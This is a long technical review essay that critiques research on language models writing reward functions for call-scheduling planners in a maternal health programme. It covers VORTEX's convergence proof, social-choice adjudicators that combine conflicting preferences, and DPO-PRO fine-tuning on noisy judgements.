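The log covers two complete rounds of the run that favoured older mothers. In the first round, task utility fell by 63, to 8,511, as older mothers' coverage rose to 53.3%. The feedback stated that the 50% target had been met, then recommended a larger bonus for older mothers "to reach 50% coverage". A fixed template probably produced these lines, since the feedback after the second round contains the same contradiction.

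The model returned the same six numbers despite the recommendation, possibly because older mothers' bonus of +0.02 was already at the top of the suggested range. If it had followed the feedback, it would probably have moved further beyond the target. The written feedback therefore had no visible effect on the bonus in this run, and the prompt alone could explain the result.

The bonuses did not change in the second round, so it shows how much the results vary by chance. Utility fell by another 14.2 and coverage rose by 0.7 points. Feedback in the style of the invented example would have described this as a small loss of utility in exchange for a small gain in coverage, although both differences were due to chance.

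### The convergence theorem

Xiong and Tambe also offer a proof that the loop ends up in a good place. Their theorem states that the bonuses converge with probability 1 to a stationary point, where the weighted score of utility and coverage has zero slope, and that the resulting policy is Pareto-optimal. It applies only if the language model's reading of the preference corresponds to "some implicit scalarization weight λ". The user doesn't have to supply a weight, but the theorem assumes that the model has one. It also rests on three numbered assumptions:

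- **Solver optimality.** For any bonus, the planner returns the best possible policy.
- **Convexity.** The distance C from the wanted coverage is a convex function of the groups' shares.
- **Gradient quality.** The written feedback provides an estimate of the gradient of the weighted score. The estimate is right on average, or its bias is bounded, and its variance is bounded.

The assumption about the solver is idealised but fairly harmless. The Whittle index gives only an approximate solution, but *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2022) describes it as usually close to optimal. Convexity holds for common distance measures, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

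The assumption about gradients is much stronger, and Xiong and Tambe call it the most critical. The gradient is a list of slopes. For each bonus, it gives the rate at which the weighted score would rise if that bonus went up a little. A person climbing a hill in fog can reach the top by following such slopes, even if each reading is a bit off, as long as the errors cancel out and the steps gradually get shorter. The proof relies on a rule of this kind:

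new bonuses = old bonuses + η × (estimated gradient)

where η is a step size that shrinks at a suitable rate. VORTEX has no such rule. The model writes six new numbers each round, and nothing makes it take smaller steps as the rounds go on.

It is also unclear where the gradient information would come from. Comparing two rounds shows the effect of only one particular change to the bonuses, which can't determine six separate slopes. If the bonuses didn't change, as in the log, the comparison contains no information about slopes. The feedback in the log is also biased, since it recommends a larger bonus whether or not the target has been met. The assumption allows a bounded bias, but the proof treats the errors as averaging zero. If the bias persists, the loop could settle wherever the bias cancels the true slope.

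The implicit λ has to stay the same throughout a run, or each round estimates the gradient of a different score. But every round adds text to the prompt, which could change λ. In experiments by Cedro and colleagues, small changes in wording changed the price a model put on an hour's wait severalfold.

Xiong and Tambe support the assumption by pointing to the structured comparison of results, but they report no test of it. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved prompts for science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic by using written feedback on its answers. The researchers then put wrong answers into the feedback, which should have made the prompts worse if the feedback worked like a gradient. Accuracy did not drop significantly in any of the 12 comparisons. The feedback seemed to help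 mainly with general features, such as the format of an answer. This is only indirect evidence against the assumption, because the tests could have missed small effects and adjusting a bonus is a simpler task than improving a prompt.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *ERFSL*, where GPT-4o adjusted the weights of a reward after reading summaries of training results. Starting with an energy weight 500 times too large, the model needed an average of 5.2 rounds to meet the user's requirements, with five sets of weights per round. The smaller GPT-4o mini needed 8.6. Each average comes from only five repetitions, but the starting error was so large that there is little doubt the models could tell which way to adjust the weight. Xie and colleagues had first turned the requirements into numerical goals, such as zero violations of a constraint, which gave the search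 a definite stopping point that a health worker's request for "slightly more calls" would not provide.

### Two errors in the proof

Even if written feedback were a perfect gradient estimate, the proof would not work as printed. One error is in the formula for how task utility responds to a bonus. Let r(z) be the bonus for mothers of type z, and n(z) the number of calls they get over the whole period. The planner maximises

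V = U + Σ r(z) × n(z)

where U is task utility. According to the envelope theorem, a standard result about maxima, V rises at the rate n(z) when r(z) goes up a little. The planner was already using the best policy, so small adjustments to that policy add nothing at first. Xiong and Tambe apply this result to U alone and conclude that U also rises at the rate n(z). But U is no longer what the planner maximises once there is a bonus.

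The mistake is obvious if every mother's bonus goes up by 0.01. Only the gaps between bonuses affect the call list, so the list stays the same, and so do task utility and coverage. But the printed formula makes task utility rise by 200, because the planner makes 20,000 calls in 50 weeks. For the same reason, the slopes in the printed gradient always add up to 20,000, so they can never all be zero and the loop in the proof has no stationary point to converge to.

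This error is easy to repair. With a bonus r for one favoured group and n calls to that group, the correct slope is

dU/dr = −r × dn/dr

At the margin, each extra call to the group lowers the base reward by r, so a larger bonus can never raise task utility. If we write the weighted score as U − wC, where w is (1 − λ)/λ, its slope is zero when r equals w times the amount by which one more call reduces C. This condition agrees with the bonus Xiong and Tambe derive elsewhere in the paper.

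The other error is harder to repair. The proof requires the weighted score to change smoothly with the bonus, but the call list changes in jumps. In the 800-mother simulation, any bonus gap between 0.021 and 0.047 produces the same call list, so the score's slope is zero inside that range and undefined at its ends. Xiong and Tambe deal with this using a "sensitivity factor", which they never define.

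Because of the jumps, nearly every bonus is a stationary point, including no bonus at all, so convergence to one is almost meaningless. A loop that started with no bonus and followed the exact gradient would never move, leaving low-income mothers at 22%.

Wang and colleagues had the same problem when they trained a prediction model for ARMMAN's planner. They replaced the strict choice of the top mothers with a soft version, in which each mother's probability of a call changes smoothly with her index. The same change might fix the theorem. But software could then calculate the gradient itself, given a value for λ and a target, so written feedback would be unnecessary.

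### Any bonus reaches the frontier

Part of the theorem's conclusion holds without the loop. If the planner is exact and only low-income mothers receive a bonus r greater than 0, the resulting policy maximises task utility U plus r for each call to a low-income mother. This policy is Pareto-optimal with respect to task utility and the low-income share of calls, because any policy that did at least as well on both and better on one would have a higher total.

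This argument holds without feedback, convergence or a language model. It applies equally to a gap of 0.03, which gives low-income mothers 36% of the calls, and to a bonus of 1,000, which gives them all of the calls. A guarantee of reaching the frontier therefore rules out waste, but it doesn't help a health worker get the policy she had in mind, because policies she would hate are also on the frontier.

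Even the guarantee against waste can fail when there is a target. Xiong and Tambe's second objective is to come close to the wanted coverage, not to maximize it, so once a group has passed its target, a larger bonus makes both objectives worse. This appears to have happened in the paper's best-known result, the rise in low-income mothers' share from 22% to 75%, if the run used the printed target of 50%. The share went from 28 points below the target to 25 points above it, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target fell only from about 0.16 to 0.13. A bonus gap of 0.07 would have hit the target exactly and reduced total reward by 1.0% instead of 3.2%.

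The older mothers' run has a milder version of the same problem. At 53.3%, they were already above the target, and the derived formula never gives a group above its target a larger bonus than a group below it, whatever the value of λ. Using the bonus in only a little over two runs out of five would bring the average share to 50% and reduce utility by about 27 units instead of 63. Both figures are rough because they come from single simulation runs. The model repeatedly gave the same answer, but the policy it settled on was not Pareto-optimal for the target in its prompt.

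### The comparison with the Decision-Language Model

Xiong and Tambe compared VORTEX with the Decision-Language Model over five rounds, using Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50 independent trials per experiment. They tested several preferences in the health simulation and two in the anti-poaching patrol simulation, one for areas with many animals and one for areas that are easy to reach. They conclude that VORTEX is more balanced and reliable. They report that when the instruction favoured low-income mothers, VORTEX's task utility dropped at first and then stayed high, while coverage rose steadily. The Decision-Language Model's results fluctuated, and its coverage peaked just as its task utility collapsed.

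VORTEX's greater stability is an advantage for an organisation that wants to protect its original objective, but it isn't surprising, because a small bonus on the old reward limits how much utility the planner can give up for each call it moves. The Decision-Language Model's new rewards set no such limit. The comparison changes both the type of reward and the type of feedback, so it can't show which made VORTEX more stable.

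A better test of the feedback would compare VORTEX with a version that adjusts the same kind of bonus without a language model. If the programme has a target, a very simple search may be enough. In the 800-mother example, a 50% share requires a bonus gap between 0 and 0.3. The midpoint, 0.15, gives 78%, so the search next tries 0.075, which gives 50%. Finishing in two simulations was lucky, and the search would be more complicated with several favoured groups, but it is the obvious alternative to a loop of written comments.

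In the patrol simulation, sending more patrols to areas with many animals requires a bonus gap of 0.42, more than ten times the widest gap that the health prompt suggests. Either the patrol prompt allowed much larger bonuses, which would mean an engineer had already adapted the range to the problem, or VORTEX couldn't have raised those areas' share of patrols with a planner that ranks areas by index.

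Xiong and Tambe also show two runs that started from the same policy and settled at different trade-offs, one with higher task utility and the other with higher preference satisfaction. They present this as evidence that VORTEX can serve people with different priorities, but they don't say how the runs differed. If someone had asked for more coverage in one of them, the result would show that written instructions can replace a weight. If both runs had the same instructions, the trade-off depended on chance, and a health worker could get either policy.

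Xiong and Tambe suggest that a person who dislikes the final trade-off could say so, for instance by asking for more coverage despite the loss of efficiency, and start another run. The health worker would then set the weight herself in small steps, after seeing what was lost at each one. This is the most promising use of written feedback in the paper, but the reported experiments do not include it. In them, the system generated the comments without any information about when she would want to stop.

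### Similar loops in 2026

Other researchers have built similar loops. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Intelligent Resource Allocation* (2026) describes a scheduler for large networks of connected devices. After each cycle, software adds the rewards earned and any broken constraints to the language model's next prompt. Reporting a broken constraint is simpler than judging whether a loss was "slight", because the limit is set in advance. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) names two general drawbacks of rewards written by language models: the repeated queries are expensive, and biased or inconsistent language feedback can distort a bandit's decisions over the long run.

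The method closest to VORTEX has no reward bonus. In *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia*, Trabelsi, Xiong, Tambe and colleagues (2026) worked with Ethiopia's health ministry on choosing which basic health posts to upgrade. VORTEX needs a numerical reward for every piece of advice, which they consider a practical bottleneck. In their system, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the advice and decides how many upgrades each district should get, moving one or two per round. A separate algorithm chooses the exact sites, at each step adding the one that brings the most new people within two hours' walk of a facility. The model then comments on how the plan and population coverage changed, and these comments go into the next prompt.

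Two numbers, α and β, limit how far the advice can reduce coverage. For roughly a share α of the sites, the algorithm may overrule the district plan whenever the best site within the plan would reach fewer than β times as many new people as the best site anywhere. The final plan is then certain to cover at least

1 − e^(−αβ)

of the population that the best possible plan would cover. With both numbers at 1, the guarantee is 63%. With α at 0.5 and β at 1, it is 39%, and with α at 0, it disappears.

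Trabelsi and colleagues tested whether the written comments help, which Xiong and Tambe had not done. In one version, the model wrote a reflection on the last change before revising the plan. In the other, it received the numerical differences and revised the plan directly. Plans revised after a reflection followed the advice more closely in all three regions tested but covered slightly fewer people. Comments that drew on three earlier rounds worked no better than comments on one, so VORTEX may gain little from keeping all of them.

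These results are encouraging for written feedback, but no person judged the plans. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both the 20 pieces of advice and the function that scored how well the plans followed them. The researchers also ran the test with α at 0, so the coverage guarantee that both versions met was zero. For actual use, they want Ethiopian officials to set α and β, and expect regions to choose different values.

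## Instructions that contain several preferences

When the health worker favours two groups instead of one, they compete for calls with each other as well as with everyone else. In *Balancing Act*, Verma and colleagues use the instruction "Prioritize low-income beneficiaries and older beneficiaries". The table shows how the planner distributes the 400 weekly calls in the 800-mother simulation when it adds a bonus of 0.04 for one group or both.

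| Bonus of 0.04 for | Low-income share of calls | Older share | Less educated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 22% | 39% | 42% |
| low-income mothers | 36% | 25% | 28% |
| older mothers | 22% | 53% | 50% |
| both groups | 36% | 61% | 42% |

The low-income bonus moves calls only from older mothers with high incomes to younger mothers with low incomes, so it serves the instruction's preference for low-income mothers but works against its preference for older mothers. Bonuses for both groups raise both groups' shares of calls and lower the share for younger mothers with high incomes.

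The last column covers less educated mothers, whom the instruction doesn't mention. They lose a third of their calls under the low-income bonus. Income and education are unrelated in this simulation, but the low-income mothers just below the cut-off happen to be highly educated. In real populations these features are also correlated, and the loss can instead fall on highly educated people, as in the earlier *Balancing Act* example.

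The word "and" is also ambiguous. An instruction to favor poor and older women could mean women who are poor or older, or only women who are both. The prompt for the ARMMAN data includes a sample answer to "Prioritize agents that are older and rich" that rewards only women who are both. The paper prints two candidates for an instruction to focus on young mothers "and also" on those with low education. Both reward only women who meet both conditions, so the planner would get no reward for a young mother with a degree.

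The Decision-Language Model of Behari and colleagues leaves the choice of reward to the language model, which bases it on simulated results. Verma and colleagues found that these choices were unpredictable. Some strongly favoured one of the two groups named in the instruction. Others were worse for both groups than another available reward, or harmed one group while helping the other.

### Taking the final choice away from the language model

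In Verma and colleagues' alternative, the Social Choice Language Model, Gemini Pro writes the rewards in the same loop as in the Decision-Language Model, but with a Whittle-index planner and five rounds of four candidates. All 20 candidates then go to a separate component, the adjudicator, whereas the Decision-Language Model would return Gemini Pro's last pick.

The adjudicator is based on social choice theory, which studies how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision. It treats the 20 rewards as candidates in an election and the clauses of the instruction, such as "prioritize older beneficiaries", as voters. The system can compute each clause's score for each reward in two ways.

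The simulator scorer first gives the clause to the Decision-Language Model on its own, to get a reward for that clause alone. It then measures how much of this reward a candidate's policy earns, and compares the result with the policy under the programme's old reward:

score = (reward earned − reward earned by old policy) / (reward earned by old policy)

A score of 0.1 means the candidate serves the clause 10% better than the old policy. The other scorer is a language model that reads the clause, the candidate's code and the simulated results for each group, then rates how well the candidate matches the clause from 1 to 5. This scorer is faster because it doesn't need a separate reward for each clause.

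The simulator scorer makes the final choice instead of the language model, but it still relies on rewards that the model writes. In one printed example, the instruction was to focus on young mothers and the model returned `state * agent_feats[7]`, but feature 7 in the prompt's list is having completed 6th to 9th grade. If the scorer used that reward for the "young" clause, the adjudicator would favor policies that help women with that level of schooling. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that simulator scores become unreliable when the rewards for individual clauses are poor.

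### Three ways to combine the scores

To pick a winner, the adjudicator combines each candidate's scores into one number with a welfare function, which the user chooses. Verma and colleagues take theirs from a family called the generalised p-mean:

f(s₁, …, sₗ) = ( (s₁ᵖ + … + sₗᵖ) / l )^(1/p)

Here l is the number of clauses and p is a number no greater than 1. The lower p is, the more the weakest score counts. The paper tests three values:

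- With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. This is the utilitarian rule.
- At p = 0, where the formula itself is undefined, its limit is the geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product. This is the Nash rule.
- As p goes to −∞, only the lowest score counts. This is the egalitarian rule.

In a textbook on welfare economics, Moulin calls the same three rules the most important of their kind. A small example shows how they differ.

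| Candidate | Low-income score | Older score | Utilitarian | Nash | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

The utilitarian rule picks A, and the other two pick B. The winner changes at a p of about 0.6, but most health workers would not know how to interpret that number. Kim and colleagues warn that a small change in p can lead to a very different policy.

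However, their own results suggest that a poor choice of p may do little harm. They used the Social Choice Language Model to produce 200 rewards for ARMMAN's data and trained a policy on each. A single well-chosen policy reached at least 92% of the best available score at every p they checked, and a set of two reached 98%. A policy picked at random from the 200 averaged only 48%. But policies with similar overall scores can differ a good deal in whom they help.

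The scale of the scores also matters, because multiplying all of one clause's scores by the same number can change the winner under the utilitarian and egalitarian rules, though not under the Nash rule. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) includes a table of the comparisons that different welfare functions require. Adding scores makes sense only if a point on one scale is worth as much as a point on another, while taking the minimum requires that levels on different scales be comparable. The philosopher Nebel argues in *Utils and Shmutils* that the facts about well-being don't single out one scale for measuring it.

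The simulator scorer uses percentage changes, so the utilitarian rule tends to favour small groups, where a few calls produce a large percentage gain. If older mothers now have 100 engaging weeks and low-income mothers have 1,000, ten more weeks for older mothers count as much as 100 more for low-income mothers. The rule maximises the average score of the clauses, which may not maximise the number of mothers who listen.

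### When a score is negative

Verma and colleagues define the p-mean only for scores above zero, but a percentage change is zero for the old policy and negative for any candidate that serves a clause worse. The average and the minimum still work with negative numbers, but the product does not. A candidate that makes things 30% worse for low-income mothers and 20% worse for older mothers has a product of (−0.3) × (−0.2) = 0.06. One that improves things by 10% for both groups has a product of 0.01, so the Nash rule would choose the harmful candidate.

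The paper doesn't explain how its software avoids this. An obvious remedy is to add 1 to every score, so that a 10% gain becomes 1.1 and a 30% loss becomes 0.7. The products are then 0.56 and 1.21, and the rule picks the better candidate. This wouldn't affect the other two rules' choices, but it would make the Nash rule behave much like the utilitarian one, because for small changes x and y, (1 + x)(1 + y) is close to 1 + x + y. The two rules did perform almost identically with simulator scores in the experiments, which would fit such a remedy.

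### A guarantee for noisy scores

Simulations vary by chance, so the adjudicator works with estimated scores. Verma and colleagues prove that moderate errors do limited damage. Suppose every estimate lies between α times the true score and 1/α times the true score, where α is at most 1. The winner's true welfare then falls short of the best candidate's by at most a share of

1 − α²

The proof uses two properties of the p-mean: it never falls when a score rises, and multiplying all the scores by α multiplies the result by α. The winner's true welfare is therefore at least α times its estimated welfare. That estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best candidate, which is at least α times that candidate's true welfare. The winner's true welfare is therefore at least α² times the best candidate's, so with α = 0.9 the loss is at most 19%.

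In the example above, errors of this size could reduce A's utilitarian score from 0.55 to 0.495 and raise B's from 0.50 to 0.556. The adjudicator would then choose B and lose 9% of the best possible welfare.

The guarantee is much weaker for the scores the system actually uses. If the language model rates a candidate 1 when it deserves a 2, α is 0.5 and the bound rises to 75%. When the scores are percentage changes, α is also 0.5 if the simulator reports a true gain of 2% as 1%. If it reports that gain as a loss, no α satisfies the condition.

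Adding 1 to the scores makes the bound look better without solving the problem. The true score is then 1.02 and the estimate 1.01, which gives an α of about 0.99 and a bound of about 2%. But 2% of 1.02 is as large as the whole gain. The guarantee is also relative to only the 20 candidates, so it offers no protection if all of them are bad.

### The test with two favoured groups

Verma and colleagues ran their main test on 12 instructions, each favouring two groups defined by income, education or age. A typical instruction is to prioritise people with low income and people of high age. They tested every instruction on 15 simulated programmes of 2,100 mothers, with 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. To evaluate the results, they took "low" and "high" to mean the lowest and highest brackets of a feature and measured how much engagement in the favoured bracket changed compared with the old policy.

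The table gives the averages for the simulations based on ARMMAN's data. The standard errors are between 0.6 and 1.8 percentage points.

| Method | Sum of the two groups' changes | Change for the worse-served group |
|---|---|---|
| One query to the language model | −0.9% | −7.3% |
| Decision-Language Model | 6.2% | −5.3% |
| Decision-Language Model, with advice on choosing | 4.3% | −5.0% |
| Simulator scores, utilitarian | 21.5% | 2.2% |
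| Simulator scores, Nash | 20.6% | 2.1% |
| Simulator scores, egalitarian | 11.5% | 2.1% |
| Language-model ratings, utilitarian | 8.7% | −6.5% |
| Language-model ratings, Nash | −0.7% | −9.9% |
| Language-model ratings, egalitarian | 8.2% | −1.6% |

When asked to prioritize two groups, the Decision-Language Model raised engagement by an average of 11.5% in one but lowered it by an average of 5.3% in the other. All three rules avoided this average loss when they used simulator scores, which is good evidence that a separate selection step helps.

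The utilitarian rule gave the better-served group a gain of about 19% and the other about 2%. The egalitarian rule halved the better-served group's average gain and left the worse-served group's unchanged, although it was expected to help the worse-served group more. It did help that group more when Verma and colleagues counted three brackets as "low" or "high" instead of one.

Ratings from the language model were much less useful. The paper describes them as better than all the methods without an adjudicator, but the detailed results don't support this. With the Nash rule, the ratings did worse than the Decision-Language Model on both measures. A scale from 1 to 5 may be too coarse to separate 20 candidates, many of which must get the same ratings.

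Verma and colleagues also conclude that better prompting isn't enough, because adding advice on how to choose to the prompt helped the Decision-Language Model only a little. But the prompt they print for that version contradicts itself, asking for a focus on high education at the start and on low education at the end. If the prompts in the experiment had the same mistake, the comparison was unfair to that method.

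A larger limitation is that nobody knows how these mothers would respond to calls. The researchers took the mothers' features, and their behaviour without calls, from ARMMAN's records, but they generated the effects of calls with a formula because live calls were too rare to give reliable estimates. If the formula's weights follow the order in which the paper lists the features, the simulated calls work better for older, poorer and more educated mothers. An instruction to favour low-income and older mothers would then be relatively easy to follow, but it might be harder to follow in a real population.

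### Protecting people the instruction doesn't mention

The same method can limit side effects, because the user can add clauses that don't set priorities. If an instruction mentions income and age, she can add "do not change the utility distribution" for education. The system uses the earth mover's distance to compare how engagement is spread across education levels before and after. This distance measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. She can also add a clause to maximise total engagement.

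Verma and colleagues tested these clauses on the 12 two-part instructions and six that favour one group. For comparison, they put the same requests into the Decision-Language Model's prompt. The gains below are for the groups named in each instruction, summed where there are two. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

| Method | Gain for named groups | Unintended shift | Loss of total engagement |
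|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model, priorities only | 6.8% | 0.302 | 6.2% |
| The same, told to avoid side effects | −0.3% | 0.276 | – |
| The same, told to maximise the total | 3.4% | – | 5.7% |
| Social Choice Language Model, priorities only | 13.1% | 0.316 | 5.4% |
| The same, with clauses against side effects | 15.4% | 0.099 | – |
| The same, with a clause for the total | 8.9% | – | 3.9% |
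| The same, with both kinds of clause | 11.5% | – | 3.9% |

When the requests were only in the prompt, the unintended shift hardly changed and the named groups lost all of their gain. Gemini Pro had to compare long lists of engagement figures by reading them, which is a poor way to do arithmetic. Writing the same requests as separate clauses reduced the shift by more than two thirds. The gain rose slightly, from 13.1% to 15.4%, but this could be chance.

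This success is partly due to the adjudicator selecting candidates by the same distance measure that the researchers used to grade the shift, which Gemini Pro did not have access to. For the named groups, the researchers graded with a different measure from the one used in selection, to avoid giving the adjudicator an unfair advantage. The results for the total engagement clause show a more ordinary trade-off, with a smaller loss in total engagement and a smaller gain for the named groups.

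A clause against shifts also preserves what the old policy did, so if less educated mothers were already getting few calls, the clause helps keep it that way. Killian, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, instead build fairness between groups into the planner's objective. One version maximises the reward of the worst-off group, and another maximises the product of the groups' rewards. In three simulated settings, their planners were up to several times more equitable than existing ones without a drastic loss of total reward. Their groups consist of people, so a group can count even if no instruction names it.

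### What the user still has to decide

With the scores and the welfare function fixed, anyone can check why a candidate won. This is an improvement on a language model's unexplained preference, which may also change with the prompt, while a formula outside the model does not. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), where language models allocated work to simulated recipients, limiting the length of the models' answers made them favour efficiency more, while threats or temptations in the prompt made their allocations fairer and less efficient.

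But someone has to choose the formula, and a health worker who can't name a trade-off weight may find it no easier to choose between an average, a product and a minimum. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) show how to infer the formula from a policy maker's past judgements, including comparisons between pairs of outcomes. They prove that a manageable number of examples is enough to learn a p-mean, even if the judgements are noisy. ARMMAN's staff would have to make new comparisons, because its old call lists mostly record what the planner preferred.

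The user may also want one clause to count more than another. Verma and colleagues suggest multiplying each clause's score by an importance weight, but they write this out only for the utilitarian rule, and it fails for the other two. Under the Nash rule, doubling every candidate's low-income score doubles every product, so the same candidate wins. Under the egalitarian rule, the same doubling makes the low-income score less likely to be the lowest, so the clause meant to count more has less influence. The weights would have to be exponents in the Nash rule and divisors in the egalitarian one.

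Preferences can receive different weights without anyone choosing them. Repeating a clause doubles its influence under the utilitarian rule but has no effect under the egalitarian one. The system also rescales the scores for side effects and total engagement so that the worst of the 20 candidates gets 0 and the best gets 1, which means a bad candidate can change which of the good ones wins. In an invented example, candidate A raises the named group's engagement by 10% and earns 1,000 engaging weeks in total, the most of any candidate, while B raises it by 50% and earns 980. If the worst candidate earns 960, A scores 1 for total engagement and B scores 0.5. With the group's gains added, A wins by 1.1 to 1.0. If the worst earns 800, B scores 0.9 for total engagement and wins by 1.4 to 1.1.

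The method also doesn't settle what "slightly" means. In a 2025 version of the paper, Verma and colleagues suggest that security staff could ask for "slightly more air marshals on routes to Tokyo and Paris". However, their experiments used no degree words, and the simulator scores don't indicate when a group has received enough. A candidate that favours older mothers more usually scores higher on the clause about them. A language model that rates the candidates could mark down one that goes too far, but the result would depend on how the model interprets "slightly". Otherwise, the user has to add a clause for total engagement and decide how much weight to give it relative to the others.

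## Training a model on noisy judgements of rewards

The systems described so far use a language model as released and simulate several candidate rewards for each new instruction. A programme can also fine-tune a model, or train it further on examples of one task, so that it writes a good reward at the first attempt. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, give several reasons for doing this with a small open model. Non-profits often can't send sensitive data to a commercial provider, but they can run an open model on their own computers. Reflection is also slow, because every candidate needs its own planning run and simulation, and small models may be poor at it.

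Confidentiality is a weaker reason here than in many other uses because the published prompts contain totals for groups of women and no individual records. The approach does reduce the amount of simulation needed, but it first requires a large amount of training data.

### The training data

Each training example consists of an instruction, two candidate reward functions and a judgement of which one fits the instruction better. Kim and colleagues started with 190 instructions similar to those in the Decision-Language Model's test. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, wrote 20 reward functions for each. The researchers ran the Whittle-index planner on every reward function in a simulation of 2,100 mothers with 210 calls a week, then drew 50 pairs per instruction, or 9,500 pairs. GPT-4o-mini judged each pair ten times. The share of votes for one candidate is q, the estimated probability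 that it is the better one.

That comes to 3,800 planning runs and 95,000 judgements. The Decision-Language Model tried four rewards per instruction in its original test, so 3,800 runs would be enough for it to handle 950 instructions. A programme with one new instruction a week would take 18 years to issue that many. Fine-tuning makes more sense if several programmes share the model, or if none of them is allowed to use a commercial model in daily work.

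### Why the judgements are noisy

A reward function can look right and still produce the wrong call list, so a judge has to assess the resulting policy. The printed prompt gives GPT-4o-mini the code of both rewards and the number of weeks that women in each age, income and education group were engaged. In the printed example, the instruction is to focus on highly educated women. One candidate ignores engagement and only subtracts points for levels of education. Since a call can't change a woman's education, the planner has no reason to call anyone in particular. GPT-4o-mini chose the other candidate, under which total engagement was 11% higher. But women with degrees accounted for only slightly more of the engaged weeks, 9.9% instead of 9.5%, so the totals alone are weak evidence of whether the chosen reward favours them.

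The instruction is often ambiguous too. "Young" could cover one age bracket or two, and "midday" could begin at 10:30 or 12:30. If every judging prompt lists the same three kinds of group, the code is the only relevant information the judge has when the instruction is about call times.

A model can give different verdicts on the same input. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini compared 29 pairs of chatbot answers 50 times each. On average, 13.3% of its verdicts differed from its majority verdict for that pair, and on eight pairs more than 20% did. It also tended to prefer whichever answer came first. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, so verdicts may vary less when one reward is clearly better.

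### How Direct Preference Optimization uses a judgement

Engineers usually train a language model on preferences in two stages. They first train a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the separate model rates highly. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) explains that Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, omits the separate model. DPO adjusts the language model directly to make preferred text more likely and rejected text less likely.

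For two candidate rewards A and B, let

m = β × [ log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B)) ]

where π(A) is the probability that the model writes A in response to the instruction, π₀(A) is the same probability before this stage of training, and β is a constant. If m is 0, the model's relative preference between A and B has not changed. If m is positive, it has moved towards A. Training minimises

−q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log σ(−m)

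where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) turns m into a probability. For a single pair, this loss is lowest when σ(m) equals q. Ordinary DPO records only a winner, so q is always 1 or 0, and training keeps pushing m further in the winner's direction. A vote of six to four then has the same effect as a unanimous one.

### Moving q to its worst value

DPO-PRO, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, keeps the judged probability but assumes that it could be wrong by a limited amount. Before each training step, the software replaces q with the value that makes the model's current preference look worst:

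- q − √(ρq(1 − q)) if the model has moved towards A
- q + √(ρq(1 − q)) if the model has moved towards B

ρ sets how far q can move, and the software clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. With q = 0.7 and ρ = 0.1, the square root is about 0.145, so the worst value of q is 0.555 for a model that leans towards A and 0.845 for one that leans towards B. Training pushes the model towards A only until σ(m) reaches 0.555.

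The next table shows where training would settle for a single pair.

| Votes for A out of 10 | σ(m) with ordinary DPO | σ(m) with q as judged | σ(m) with DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | towards 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 7 | towards 1 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 8 | towards 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 9 | towards 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 10 | towards 1 | towards 1 | towards 1 |

A six-to-four vote has no lasting effect under DPO-PRO. As soon as the model leans towards A, the worst-case value of q falls to 0.445, which pushes the model back. With ρ at 0.1, a pair changes the model's preference only if q is above about 0.65 or below about 0.35.

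Kim and colleagues prove that the method is equivalent to adding a penalty to the ordinary loss. Away from the clipping limits, the penalty is √(ρq(1 − q)) times the size of m, so it is largest when the model is confident and the judge's votes are evenly split. Because a one-line formula gives the worst value, the method adds almost no computation to training.

With ρ set to 0.1, DPO-PRO moves q by √(q(1 − q)/10), which is exactly the standard error of a share estimated from ten votes. The researchers don't mention it, but this means the method allows for one standard error of chance variation in the voting. It makes no allowance when the vote is unanimous, although a judge who favours A only 80% of the time would still give A all ten votes about once in nine tries.

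### Results on the call-list task

To test the method, Kim and colleagues made the judgements worse on purpose. They replaced q with

(1 − α)q + α(1 − q)

which amounts to reversing the judgement with probability α. At α = 0.3, a unanimous vote becomes 0.7 and a six-to-four vote becomes 0.54. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, with three methods. Besides ordinary DPO and DPO-PRO, they used DrDPO, an earlier method that guards against errors in the instructions and candidates as well as in the judgements.

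GPT-4o-mini also graded the results by comparing the policy from each newly written reward with the policy from a reward in the training data. The table gives the share of comparisons that the new reward won, with standard errors.

| Training data | Ordinary DPO | DrDPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 55.0% ± 2.3 | 40.0% ± 1.9 | 35.3% ± 1.8 |
| α = 0.3 | 45.0% ± 2.0 | 54.8% ± 1.8 | 63.9% ± 1.9 |

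With added noise, DPO-PRO beat ordinary DPO by 19 points and was the best method in five of eight categories of instruction. Without added noise, ordinary DPO won by 20 points. A programme would train on its judge's votes as they are, which corresponds to the test without added noise. But in that test, the same model supplied the training judgements and graded the results, so the grades and judgements agree unusually well. If a health worker's judgements differed randomly from GPT-4o-mini's, the test with added noise might be the better guide. The choice between the methods thus depends on how often the judge is wrong, which the experiment doesn't measure.

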